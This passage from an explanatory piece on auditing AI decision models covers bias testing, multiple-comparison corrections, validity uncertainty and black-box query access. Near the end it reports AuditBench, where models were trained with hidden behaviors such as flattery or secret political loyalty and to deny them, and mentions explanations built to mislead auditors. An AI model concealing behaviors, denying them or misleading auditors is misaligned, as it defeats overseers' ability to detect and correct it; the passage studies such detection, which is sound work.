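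Testing many features can also produce many false findings. Suppose an auditor tests 100 features, of which five have excess influence, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The auditor should expect four correct findings and almost five false ones. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but with 100 tests this raises the number of applicants needed per arm for the same power from about 1,560 to 3,700. Ravuru and Srivastava used a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

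Arcuschin and colleagues used the strict correction when they searched for biases in hiring, lending and admissions decisions. They generated their list of candidate biases from 30 cases per task, then tested each one on hundreds or thousands of cases. Separating these steps matters because an auditor who picks a feature for looking suspicious in some data will tend to find an effect in the same data. Even so, only 67% of the biases they report have 95% intervals that exclude zero. They may have calculated the intervals without using the pairing, since a paired effect that passes such a strict test should normally have an interval that excludes zero.

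Testing more cases doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt. In Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring test, Claude Sonnet 4 favored women by between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points, depending on how the researchers signaled gender. If a feature's effect varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, an auditor who tests one prompt on a million cases could still be about 6 points away from the average effect. Testing five prompts would reduce this to about 2.6 points. But if the employer always uses the same prompt, the auditor should test that one.

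### Uncertainty about validity

Estimates of a feature's predictive validity are often less certain than estimates of its influence, because auditors can run a model thousands of times but can't create more employees or borrowers with known outcomes.

Suppose a model raises its estimate of an applicant's chance of success by 5 percentage points if the applicant has a certificate, and the auditor has measured this effect to within 1 point. The employer has records of 400 comparable employees, half of them with the certificate. About half of each group succeeded, and the success rate was 2 points higher among those with the certificate. The model therefore appears to overweight the certificate by 3 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 13, so it may instead underweight it. Measuring the certificate's influence on the model perfectly would hardly narrow the interval. Measuring the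 difference in success rates to within 2 points would take about 10,000 employees.

Selective labels or biased ratings from supervisors would add error that this interval doesn't include. An auditor should therefore calculate the interval for the gap itself and repeat the calculation with other plausible predictive references.

### What an outsider can learn

An auditor without access to a model's code can measure a feature's influence by submitting cases to the model. Yadav and colleagues prove that sensitivity to a feature is *testable* through such queries, because two models that give the same answer to every possible input have the same sensitivity. The practical question is how many queries the auditor needs.

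Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a lender scores income and debt with weights of 3 and −2 and ignores zip codes. If the lender tells a refused applicant the smallest change that would reverse the decision, that change will raise income by 3 units for every 2 units it lowers debt, and leave the zip code alone. One such explanation is enough to show that a linear model ignores a feature. For a decision tree, an auditor who sees the path behind each decision may need as many queries as the tree has branching points and endpoints. Yadav and colleagues also studied explanations that describe a region where the decision stays the same. In the worst case, these give the auditor no more information than the decisions alone, but in experiments they usually helped.

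These guarantees hold only if the auditor knows the model's type and the company answers truthfully. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that developers can produce explanations that mislead auditors.

Researchers disagree about whether auditors also need access to a model's internal states. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that they trained to have a hidden behavior, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

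With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which needed no internal access, raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or altered internal states raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made little difference on others. The agent did not always use a tool's evidence well, so a human expert might get more from internal access.

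The experiment tested behaviors rather than the influence of input features. It counted a success if any of the ten guesses was right, so it didn't measure false alarms. It suggests that query access can help a great deal in finding a problem, though internal access can still help explain why a model ignores a valid feature.

To measure the gap, an auditor needs access to outcomes more than to the model's internal states. A lender could provide most of what the comparison requires by sharing its repayment records and letting the auditor query its model.
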